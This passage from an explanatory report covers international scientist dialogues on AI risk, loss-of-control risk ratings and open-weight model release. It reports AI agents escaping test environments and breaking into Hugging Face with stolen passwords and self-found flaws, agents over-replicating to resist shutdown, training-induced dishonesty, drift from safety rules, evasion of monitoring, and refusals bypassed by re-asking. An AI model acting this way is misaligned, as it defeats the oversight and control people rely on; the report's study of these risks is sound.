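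To enforce the lines, the scientists again proposed registration, this time for large training runs as well as models. They also suggested that countries make market access depend on meeting a global standard, as judged by an international audit. A company in a country with weak rules would then lose foreign customers. The scientists also repeated their request for one-third of research budgets.

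On the second day, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an announcement from FAR.AI, a research group whose head signed the statement. This account comes from the organisers, and officials can be enthusiastic about a proposal without adopting it. But the meeting brought the scientists' wording directly to people with the power to use it, which a published letter could not guarantee.

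### The Science paper

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* appeared in the journal *Science* in May 2024, with 25 authors including Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue. An earlier version had circulated since October 2023. It was a policy article with no new experiments, so its weight came from its reasoning and its authors' reputations.

The authors also asked companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, halt it if worrying abilities appeared, and require protection against theft by foreign states.

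Their most useful idea was a set of rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached particular levels of capability. Requirements would tighten quickly if progress were fast and relax if it slowed. People who disagree about timelines could accept the same rules, because those who expect AGI to take decades would also expect the strictest rules to stay unused for decades. But the levels are difficult to measure, and a threshold doesn't help if developers notice too late that a model has passed it.

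### Venice and the problem of checking

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with how countries could trust each other's promises. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to cooperate on safety separately from their competition over AI capabilities. It used "global public good" to mean something that benefits every country, as the control of infectious disease does.

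The Venice signatories wanted national safety authorities to agree on model registration, incident reports, "tripwires" and emergency plans. Developers whose models passed an early-warning threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Makers of other dangerous technologies already write safety cases. The signatories said that tests alone give a "coarse-grained" understanding of a model, but they also admitted that the science needed to control very advanced AI did not yet exist. A strict requirement could therefore amount to a ban on the most capable systems until researchers make more progress.

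International funds would pay for research on verification, such as audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips, so that one state could check another's claims without learning all its secrets. The signatories no longer asked for one-third of research budgets. They chose a target that is easier to endorse but much harder to measure, saying that these funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development.

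### Shanghai and London

The scientists had more evidence of deception to discuss at their fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025. Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Zhou's Shanghai AI Laboratory hosted the meeting with the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that runs the series. Bengio took part remotely, according to Huanqiu, a Chinese state-backed news site. The participants wrote that some existing AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". In 2023 the scientists had described loss of control as a danger from future systems.

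IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises a statement in which scientists called for safety checks before and after release, red lines that an international body could help verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. The scientists then took the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

Two of the signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, came from CAICT, which a few months later gave loss of control over AGI medium-to-low priority. The two positions are compatible, since a person can think a danger is real and still put other work first. But we can't infer what an institution will do from the signature of someone who works there.

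The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, produced the statement on AI-driven attacks. The full text, published by Tsinghua AIR, contains more detailed recommendations than the earlier statements. The scientists said governments and developers should set legally agreed levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release, rather than rely only on voluntary promises. Trusted defenders should get early access to repair weaknesses before attackers find them. The scientists also asked governments to require companies that synthesise DNA and similar molecules to screen orders for dangerous sequences. They said the United States and China had "a particular responsibility for coordination".

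They also appealed to people who care most about AI's economic benefits, arguing that a serious disaster could destroy public trust in AI as Chernobyl did for nuclear power. This gives such people a reason to support safety rules even if they think extinction is far-fetched.

The official Chinese translation of this passage appears to misstate what is at stake, changing "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The argument doesn't depend on these figures, but a similar error in a capability threshold or an emergency agreement could cause serious problems. Brookings and Tsinghua published a glossary of AI terms in 2024 and updated it in January 2026. It lists American and Chinese definitions side by side, which helps to prevent such errors.

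The London requests are narrower than those made at Oxford, and governments could act on them sooner. For example, a health ministry can order DNA screening without taking a view on superintelligence. The statement mentions loss of control mainly as a later danger, of which current problems with cyberattacks should serve as a warning. Making narrower requests may be a sensible way to build habits of cooperation, or the scientists may have found that governments would not act on the larger ones, but it is unclear from the published texts which explanation is right.

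### The International AI Safety Reports

IDAIS participants take positions and ask others to adopt them. The International AI Safety Reports, which Bengio chairs, are meant only to set out what researchers know and where they disagree. China and other countries at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the series.

Experts from 30 countries, including China, contributed to the interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in May 2024. Bengio presented its findings in Shanghai two months later, at a forum that Concordia AI held during WAIC. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were among the senior advisers.

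Chinese participation makes it harder for officials in Beijing to dismiss the reports as Western propaganda. It also gives Chinese experts a chance to object to weak claims before publication. Because the reports do not recommend policies, an official can use their evidence without accepting any of the IDAIS red lines. But a shared description of the evidence does not settle the hardest political choices.

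A similar exercise in Singapore in April 2025 produced a list of priorities for safety research, which 88 people from 11 countries signed. They agreed to study dangerous behaviour, including cases in which AI operates outside human control. Rivals can agree on research more easily than on prohibitions because research does not require anyone to slow down.

### The Fudan meeting

Most of this work is less prominent than a declaration signed by Hinton. On 10 March 2026, nearly twenty specialists attended an afternoon workshop at Fudan University in Shanghai. The Safe AI Forum organised it with a Fudan research centre, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), and a centre at Tongji University. CGAIG's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the meeting.

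The first session compared national rules. Emmie Hine of the Safe AI Forum recommended ways for China to regulate frontier AI, and Li Wenlong of Zhejiang University looked for common ground in Chinese and American rules on labelling AI content, AI companions and training. Ideas therefore come into China as well as out of it, since a foreign researcher can make suggestions about Chinese regulation to scholars who may later advise on it.

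The second session was about international agreements. Sabrina Shih, a visiting researcher at the forum, described three ways China and the United States might verify each other's conduct, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Li Hui, of a Shanghai research institute, used expert opinion from 2019, 2020 and 2025 to discuss how a wider consensus might develop. Gao Qiqi of Fudan, who had signed the Shanghai statement, spoke about his concern over AGI.

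The participants reached "preliminary consensus on follow-up actions". CGAIG does not list the actions, so outsiders cannot check whether they happened. This is a common weakness of unofficial talks. Privacy lets people speak freely and try out ideas, but it also makes it easy to overstate what a meeting achieved.

The Safe AI Forum's head, Fynn Heide, also took a delegation to see Yao at Tsinghua that month, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The London meeting followed in April.

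### Xue Lan and Zeng Yi on Capitol Hill

On 30 April 2026, Sanders chaired a public discussion in Washington on AI's existential risks and international cooperation. The speakers were Xue, Zeng, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Wong (2026) reports in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* that the two Chinese scholars joined by video, and gives the date as 29 April, perhaps because of the time difference.

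Sanders asked Xue whether the world had come together to deal with AI as it had with nuclear war and pandemics. Xue replied that it had tried, but its efforts were fragmented and not effective enough. He attributed this to uncertainty about the risks, technology that changes faster than the rules, and geopolitical rivalry that keeps the leading countries apart.

He also disputed the idea of a race between the United States and China. In his view, companies compete to offer the best models at the least risk to society, and a new invention could put companies from other countries in the lead. This is a helpful way to present cooperation to both governments, but it understates how much each worries about the other's military use of AI.

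His practical proposal was that the two countries work together on safety standards, safety technology and "protocols for emergencies", because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) describes this as a call for "safe zones" in which researchers from both countries would:

- develop safety technology together;
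- recognise each other's standards;
- agree on protocols that let their systems work together;
- run shared systems for monitoring risk.

The phrase "safe zones" does not appear in the transcript of Xue's exchange with Sanders, which Tsinghua I-AIIG published a week later as *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Xue may have used it elsewhere in the discussion, or his staff may have chosen it to sum up his idea. The idea is close to the Venice proposal to separate safety from competition.

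The two are harder to separate in practice. A method for finding security flaws in a model can also help an attacker, and research on controlling an AI agent can make the agent more useful to an army. American export controls and China's own secrecy would also limit what researchers could share. A safe zone could probably begin with incident reports and test methods, which reveal less than a model's trained parameters or training data.

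Xue's institute reported that all four speakers considered uncontrollable AI a plausible outcome. Zeng certainly did, but Xue did not give the same warning in the published exchange. He spoke only of "AI risks" and never mentioned extinction or loss of control, although he had signed statements that did. He spent much of his time on agile governance and the gap between rich and poor countries.

Sanders could publicise the proposal but could not accept it on behalf of the US government. Two weeks later, Trump said that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". In September, The Straits Times reports, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the official dialogue was in place and that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The system resembles Xue's emergency protocols and the incident reports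 proposed in Venice. The scientists may have helped to make the idea familiar, but the summer's cyberattacks also gave both governments reason to consider it, and no public evidence connects Bessent's proposal to either source.

### The comparison with Pugwash

The Beijing signatories wrote that scientific and governmental coordination had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. The best-known example is the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in July 1957. One of them was Zhou Peiyuan, a physicist from Peking University.

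Pugwash gave scientists a place to work on problems that their governments found hard to discuss. They studied how to detect distant nuclear explosions with instruments, which mattered for any ban on testing. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all tests except those underground, where they could not agree on inspections. Participants also helped persuade Soviet experts that missile defences could make war more likely, and the superpowers limited these defences by treaty in 1972. Pugwash and one of its founders, Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

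Pugwash's exact influence on the test ban is hard to measure, because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also gave leaders a strong reason to want one. Pugwash scientists could supply methods and arguments, but a treaty was not possible until the leaders wanted it.

IDAIS works similarly. Scientists meet privately, agree on a text and take it home to people with power. Critics of both have doubted the independence of participants from a communist country. Soviet scientists came to Pugwash with their government's approval, but this also made Moscow more likely to hear what they had learned. The same may be true of Xue or Fu.

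Xue himself made a nuclear comparison when speaking about the research priorities agreed in Singapore. He said that rival governments do not want "nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries" (Euronews, 2025). The comparison works well for accidents, since neither government gains if a rival's AI escapes and attacks hospitals everywhere, but less well for capabilities that governments want, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software.

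Academics who study AI are also in a different position from the Pugwash physicists, some of whom had helped to build nuclear weapons or advised the officials in charge of them. Companies hold much of the knowledge about the most capable AI models and decide what outsiders may see. A professor may understand neural networks extremely well and still not know what a company's newest model did in recent tests. That weakens the first part of the case for academics, that they understand the systems.

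The scientists who sign IDAIS statements also do not control the laboratories. Pugwash scientists did not control the missiles either, but their governments did, so persuading a government was enough. With AI, even if scientists persuade a government, it still has to make companies comply, and they may resist. This is easier in China, where the CAC can keep a product off the market, than in the United States, but Chinese scientists cannot use the CAC's power to help their American colleagues.

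A few people from companies take part. Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun signed in Shanghai, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI or Google DeepMind is on the published lists for the first four meetings. Zhou Bowen, who runs a laboratory that trains large models, took part in Shanghai but is not on the list of signatories, though two of his researchers signed.

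AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear weapons and changes much faster. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but an AI model can fit on a few disks. The test ban came six years after the first Pugwash meeting, whereas the London scientists expected some small groups to acquire state-level cyber capabilities within a year.

Political crises can interrupt scientific contacts. Chinese scientists stopped attending the Pugwash conferences after 1960, as Beijing's relations with Moscow broke down, and did not return until the mid-1980s. Private money can keep a dialogue going when an American president loses interest, but scientists still need their government's permission to attend.

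### Whether a few people speak for everyone

Several Chinese scientists contributed to more than one of these documents. Yao has signed all five IDAIS statements. Zeng signed the first three, and Xue and Fu signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Fifteen of the 32 signatories in Shanghai worked in China, and six of them had posts at Tsinghua. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue also helped write the *Science* paper, and Yao and Zhang advised on the 2026 safety report. Treating each document as separate evidence of Chinese opinion therefore counts some people several times.

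The organisers invite people who are willing to discuss extreme risks, and those who disagree with the final text presumably do not sign. The Safe AI Forum exists to reduce such risks, and foundations with the same aim provide much of the money for unofficial talks. China Focus treats the close professional ties among the people involved as a strength, because contacts can survive if one dialogue ends. For example, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Heide of the Safe AI Forum both spent time at the same research centre in Oxford. But people with similar training and supporters may also share blind spots.

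Chan (2026), however, writes in *China is scared of AI* that existential risk is neither central to Chinese AI policy nor part of the country's technology culture. He says that Chinese companies also work on self-improving AI but believe runaway progress is a long way off, partly because they have less computing power. If he is right, an American who met only IDAIS participants would badly misjudge what a Chinese company or ministry is likely to accept.

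Whether the scientists are representative matters more for some tasks than for others. A messenger does not have to be representative. It matters more that both sides trust the messenger, and trust grows when the same people keep meeting. A red line can still be a good idea if few people proposed it. Representativeness matters much more when organisers describe a text as the view of "Western and Chinese scientists", as they did in Venice, because this suggests a breadth of agreement that nobody has measured.

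A wider group might not produce a better text. The 16 associations represent far more Chinese scientists than IDAIS does, and they also mention loss of control and self-replication. But they list these among many other risks, follow the government's foreign policy closely, and do not call for mandatory shutdowns or ask anyone to commit a third of their budget. A small group can make a specific, unwelcome demand that a large official body would probably weaken.

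The simplest improvement would be to include more signatories who doubt the danger or would have to carry out the rules. An engineer from DeepSeek could say whether a proposed test is practical, and a scientist who thinks AGI is decades away could point out which requests assume it is closer. The statement would probably ask for less, but officials would learn more from who signed it.

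## How near and how likely is loss of control?

Two Chinese specialists can give the same probability for loss of control while disagreeing about nearly all the assumptions behind it, because any such forecast combines beliefs about how capable AI systems will become, how soon, and whether ordinary regulation can keep up.

Suppose two officials each put the chance of losing control of an AI system by 2035 at 5%. The first thinks there is a 50% chance that systems will be capable of escaping control by then, and a 10% chance that regulation would fail to stop such a system. The second puts these chances at 10% and 50%. If a new model turns out to have this capability, the first official should raise the estimate to 10% and the second to 50%.

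CAICT's medium-to-low ranking of loss of control depends mostly on how soon AGI is expected, while Gao Wen's warning is about what would happen once it arrived. Evidence that AGI is near should therefore change CAICT's ranking. It would also make Gao's warning more urgent, but it wouldn't change his view of the danger.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". It distinguishes a system's ability to undermine control from its propensity to do so, meaning how often and why it uses that ability. It adds that people could cause loss of control deliberately, by releasing highly autonomous systems.

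### Shanghai AI Laboratory's ratings

Zhou Bowen's laboratory has tried to turn these questions into ratings. For Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), its researchers tested 18 Chinese and foreign models that were available by 10 July 2025. They considered where a model would operate, who or what might cause harm, and which capability the harm would require. From this they derived red lines, which mark intolerable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning of scenarios that could lead to them. The lines separate three zones:

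- In the green zone, the risk is manageable, and developers can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, developers should strengthen the safeguards and control the release.
- In the red zone, developers should suspend development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risk.

No model reached the red zone, but the results varied a good deal from one kind of risk to another:

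| Risk | Where the models fell |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

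Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, fell in the yellow zone for self-replication and deception, two of the risks closest to loss of control. The researchers assigned no zone for collusion because it depends on how several agents interact, which can't be judged from a single model's capability. They also found that safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newer models.

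The green rating for AI research is weak evidence about how soon AI could improve itself. The researchers tested whether a model would pretend to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing different ones. They did not measure how much AI research a model could do by itself.

The laboratory published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in February 2026. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and updated five of the seven areas. They concluded that current risks were "manageable" but needed more rigorous and continuous monitoring. In 32 simulated computer environments, the models had only limited success with cyberattacks when working without help.

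Their findings on deception and autonomy were more worrying. If 1% to 5% of the data used for further training was flawed, a model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects. Agents that built up memories and tools tended to drift from their safety rules, and reminding them of the rules gave only superficial protection. However, agents that rewrote their instructions after reading Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became no easier to attack. Liu, Yu and colleagues caution that Moltbook had unusually many posts about security, so agents might learn worse lessons elsewhere.

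The researchers also ran a simulation in which an automatic process kept shutting down a service that an agent had to keep available. Most models noticed the problem, but few managed to move the service out of danger, and some created far more copies than they needed. This is evidence of ability and poor judgement, but weaker evidence of a drive to survive, because the researchers had told the agents to keep the service running. This test also used the older models from 2025, so the results probably understate what systems could do by the time the new version appeared.

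### Concordia AI's risk monitor

A single assessment goes out of date quickly, so Concordia AI repeats its tests as new models come out. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform gives models a risk index in each of four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It tracks the trend with the "cumulative maximum", the highest index any model has reached so far.

For example, if four models released in turn scored 20, 16, 30 and 24 for loss of control (invented figures), the cumulative maximum after each release would be 20, 20, 30 and 30. It would have risen by 50%, even though the newest model scored lower than the one before it and the four averaged only 22.5.

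Concordia AI also found a 50% rise for loss of control over the year covered by its report for the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary on the online forum LessWrong, the cumulative maximum of the risk index rose by 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. This measure makes sense if one dangerous model is enough to cause a disaster. But it can never fall, so it cannot show whether the industry is becoming safer. The trends for individual companies are more useful for that. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four areas, while the cyberattack indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell.

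Concordia AI found in its report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that refusals are much easier to train and check than an agent's conduct during a long task, which few customers or regulators examine. If models become more capable while this kind of safety stays the same, the danger grows even if no model scores worse on safety tests.

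Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. On 12 August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. In 2025 it had found a much slower rise of 17% to 50% over a whole year. The faster rise suggests that policymakers cannot count on a long, gradual warning.

An index can multiply after a model improves only slightly if it gives much more weight to capability above a certain level and the model crosses that level. That may still be the right way to score a risk, since an agent that can complete nine of the ten steps of an attack is much less dangerous than one that can complete all ten. An index can also jump because the tests changed. This jump came within a month of a new version of the platform, so the old and new figures are comparable only if Concordia AI scored both sets of models in the same way.

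### Testing a score against failures

Neither the zones nor the indices establish that a model with a worse score is more likely to escape control. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team led from Tsinghua, tried to test such a link in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They scored 13 models on three factors: motives that differ from what people intend, the capability to cause harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They then multiplied the three scores.

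Multiplying invented scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5 gives 0.24. If better monitoring halves the last score, the result falls to 0.12, even though the model is just as capable. If any score is zero, so is the result. This assumes that a very capable system poses no danger if it has no harmful motive or if people can always catch it in time.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues then compared the scores with how often, in contained simulations, the models completed a harmful task unnoticed. The correlation was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Two models with similar capabilities could have quite different failure rates, which supports the researchers' decision to measure more than capability.

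They describe the score as a way to predict loss of control before it happens, but the evidence doesn't establish that it can. They designed the simulations around the same three factors as the score, so we should expect some agreement between them. For individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57. Even the higher figure is imprecise because they tested only 13 models, five of them from the Qwen family. A standard calculation gives a range of roughly 0.5 to 0.95. There is also no real case of lasting loss of control to check the score against.

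Other published tests have similar limits. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examined whether such tests measure what they are supposed to measure, cover all of it, and give results that hold in the real world. It found only "weak plausibility" for loss of control, but attributed this to the immaturity of the tests and said it did not mean that the risk was low. The thin evidence is therefore not proof of safety, and it does not support claims that loss of control is close.

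### Why Chinese companies may expect self-improvement later

Much of the argument about timing concerns AI that improves itself. According to Chan, American technology leaders think this process could soon speed up beyond human control, while Chinese companies have longer timelines because of their slower progress and shortage of computing power. He thinks Chinese policymakers seem to share the companies' outlook, and therefore concentrate on securing supply chains and spreading AI through the economy. They would have little reason to accept a slowdown, since they don't believe a crisis is imminent.

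Computing power would matter because researchers have to test new ideas by training models, which uses a lot of chips. An AI system might propose a thousand improvements in a day, but a company with enough chips to try only ten would not progress a hundred times faster than if the system had proposed ten. A company that is short of chips would reach this limit sooner than a competitor with more.

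Chan cites no survey, document or executive for what the companies believe, but people who attended the World AI Conference in July offer some support for his account. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin writes that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. He found loss of control "largely absent from lab priorities", though it was gaining attention at some safety institutions. These are impressions from conference conversations, and a company with no view on when a danger will arrive may ignore it because no regulator asks about it.

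Chan's claim about policymakers also fits some officials better than others. TC260's drafters already see a self-accelerating trend, and Chan mentions limited signs that Beijing is starting to take large-scale threats more seriously.

Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading international ones. Chinese companies therefore still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, and adapting software to Chinese chips takes up their engineers' time.

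The gap in finished models appears to be narrower. Chan calls the models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot "nearly as powerful" as those of Anthropic and OpenAI. This is consistent with his argument, because catching up with a known result usually takes less computing power than finding it first. But it makes a chip shortage an unreliable guide to timing. If a method of self-improvement worked in California and became known, Chinese companies might be able to copy it without repeating all the failed experiments.

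The size of the American lead could also become evidence about self-improvement. If American systems begin to improve themselves quickly and chips are the main limit, the lead should widen. If it stays small for another two years, either self-improvement is producing less than its supporters expect or its benefits are spreading quickly to competitors.

Even if Chinese companies are right about their own systems, they may be wrong about China's exposure. An American system that escaped could attack computers in Shanghai no matter how few chips Chinese laboratories have. Less computing power could also make Chinese models less safe in the meantime. Several people told Graylin that laboratories with few resources are more likely to cut corners on testing. These people have an interest in saying so because they want the United States to relax its export controls, but safety tests do use chips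 that could otherwise be used for training.

### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July provided evidence from outside the simulations. According to *AI Briefing* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, it involved two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. They broke in using stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws that they had found. Faegre Drinker writes that the models were looking for the answers to a security test, while METR, which investigated afterwards, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. METR counted about 700 agents, out of some 1,200, that joined the attack. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the escaped models coordinated as a "collective".

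Days later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report co-led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, distinguishes these incidents from OpenAI's. OpenAI's model got around controls, whereas Anthropic's models had a way out because their test environments were badly configured.

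Anthropic's incidents fit the view that loss of control is an engineering problem, because somebody set up a test incorrectly and better procedures could prevent the same mistake. OpenAI's incident fits the scientists' warnings better, because the agents got past a barrier that was supposed to hold. They had no plan to take over the world, which fits Zeng's comparison with ants.

Neither case meets the Singapore definition of loss of control, because people were able to stop the agents. The models were also taking part in cybersecurity tests, where looking for weaknesses is part of the task. An agent that goes too far in such a test would not necessarily attack a hospital while booking appointments. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they would do it elsewhere.

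The incidents show that an escape can happen before AGI. They are also a reason not to rely on the finding by Liu, Yu and colleagues that the risk of autonomous cyberattacks is low. The team stopped testing on 31 January 2026. Their conclusion may have been right about the models they tested, but it was less than six months old when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. They could not have tested the unreleased model, which outside evaluators usually do not see until its developer gives them access.

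Concordia AI found consistently low risk indices for GPT and Claude models in 2025, but the 2026 incidents involved newer models from the same companies. This does not show that the earlier indices were wrong, because the models were different and a company may turn off safeguards for a cybersecurity test. But a model's good record in public use may be a poor guide to what its successors will do inside the company that builds them.

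### Whether regulation can keep up

The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, also assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with frontier AI. Its researchers scored them on 22 indicators in six groups, from laws and institutions to testing and cooperation, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most countries did relatively well on institutions but less well on some of the arrangements that would matter most if an agent escaped. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, or for limiting what a system may do once it is in use.

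Published rules may not work in practice, and a country may have effective arrangements that it keeps secret, so the true picture could be worse or better. The assessment also doesn't show how quickly governments can improve. China can update its guidance every year, as TC260 has done, but that may be slow compared with the technology. METR measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that AI agents can complete half the time. Liu, Yu and colleagues cited its 2025 estimate that this length doubled about every seven months, which means slightly more than a threefold increase in a year. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which means about a 17-fold increase in a year. METR warns that its estimates for tasks longer than 16 hours are very uncertain, and an agent that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily harder to control. But rules that seem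 adequate at the slower rate could be badly out of date at the faster one.

The report's contributors include people on different sides of the debate, among them Zeng, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin, researchers from CAICT and staff of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. The report does not claim to represent the position of any contributor. It says the likelihood of catastrophic and existential risks is uncertain, as are the conditions that could trigger them. It ranks misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing current concerns. But it says companies and researchers should be cautious about work that could lead to superintelligence until they have established adequate safety and control.

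This wording is compatible with both CAICT's and Zeng's positions, because uncertainty can support opposite decisions. However, the report's method tends to support Zeng's when the harm would be irreversible. Under that method, urgency depends partly on how much harm is already happening, which puts fraud ahead of extinction, but also on how much time people would have to intervene. If an AI could improve itself within weeks, people might have very little time, even though no such disaster had happened before.

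### What would change people's minds

Another escape from a test environment would probably not settle the disagreement, since each side already has an explanation for the first ones. People who rank the risk low should reconsider if an agent stayed active for weeks after its operators tried to shut it down, or if models began to evade monitoring during ordinary work unrelated to security. A Chinese company could also undermine the argument about chips by showing that AI was doing most of its research and producing much faster progress on the hardware it already had.

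Years of good behaviour by AI models would not rule out the deception that worries Yao, so it is harder to say what should reassure scientists who fear loss of control. A better test would be to train some models to hide a harmful aim, mix them with ordinary ones, and ask independent evaluators to find them. If the evaluators succeeded repeatedly, even with the most capable models, there would be much less reason to worry about deception.

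Concordia AI's monitor could also support the view that developers can manage the problem as they go, if it showed loss-of-control safety improving faster than capability for several quarters. The improvement would have to hold for new models and for tests the developers had not seen, since a company can train a model to pass a familiar test without making it safer.

Slower progress in AI would be the weakest reason for reassurance, because it would show only that there is more time, not that anyone knows how to control a superintelligence. The extra time should still matter a great deal to CAICT.

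## Do open-weight models make the risk worse?

Chinese companies publish the weights, or trained parameters, of many of their best models. They usually keep the training data and code private (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026), so an open-weight model is not fully open-source.

Safety tests usually measure a model as its developer built it, but once the weights are published, the greater risk may come from a version that someone else has altered. Scientists who think people could lose control of AI disagree about whether this makes publishing the weights too dangerous.

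### The case against release

A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, but anyone with the weights can train it further on examples in which it complies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to release advanced models, accepts that openness has benefits but concludes that neither safeguards nor existing regulation can contain this risk. Some safeguards are weak even before anyone tampers with them. The newsletter AI Under Heaven reported in July 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute got past DeepSeek's refusals on cybersecurity by asking again.

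The developer also cannot take back a published model. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a model on its own servers can fix it for everyone at once, but it cannot fix the copies people have downloaded. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised this problem at a roundtable of China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026. The problem is awkward for Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, because their 2023 statement with foreign scientists told operators to shut down every copy of a system that crosses a red line, which nobody can do once thousands of people have the files.

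Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to trace. A company that runs a model for its customers can see their requests and close suspicious accounts, but it has no record of what people do with a downloaded copy. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. CrowdStrike's discovery shows that such misuse can be detected, but it is unclear whether the hackers had downloaded the weights or used DeepSeek's own service.

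Open-weight models are less dangerous if few people can run the best ones. A senior engineer at Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to threaten China's security with these models, and that the United States already has stronger models of its own. This is more reassuring about amateurs than about a criminal group that can rent servers. The engineer's employer also publishes open-weight models.

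The link to loss of control is less direct, because weights do nothing until someone runs them. But publishing them increases the number of people who could give a capable agent broad permissions and remove its restraints, and no single operator could then stop them all.

### The case for release

Outside researchers can examine an open model's internals, retrain it to see how easily its safeguards fail, and publish what they find without the developer's approval. With a closed model, they depend on the access the company gives them. Professors outside the companies therefore gain a lot from open weights.

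Publishing weights also makes users less dependent on a few suppliers. Gu, despite his worry about recall, describes open weights as digital infrastructure that matters for sovereignty. A bank or ministry with the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off. Cheung and Wang note that a closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country, but its supplier could still cut users off.

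Poorer countries can adapt an open model without paying to train one. Cheung and Wang report quick uptake in Africa and Latin America, and developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects China to benefit because countries that use the models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. If he is right, these countries would become more dependent on Chinese rules as they rely less on American companies.

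A company can provide some of these benefits without publishing the weights, by giving them to selected researchers under contract, but independence from the supplier requires having the weights. *Beyond the Binary* therefore recommends deciding case by case and opening a model only when there is credible evidence that people can effectively reduce its risks.

### Fu Ying's reply to Yoshua Bengio

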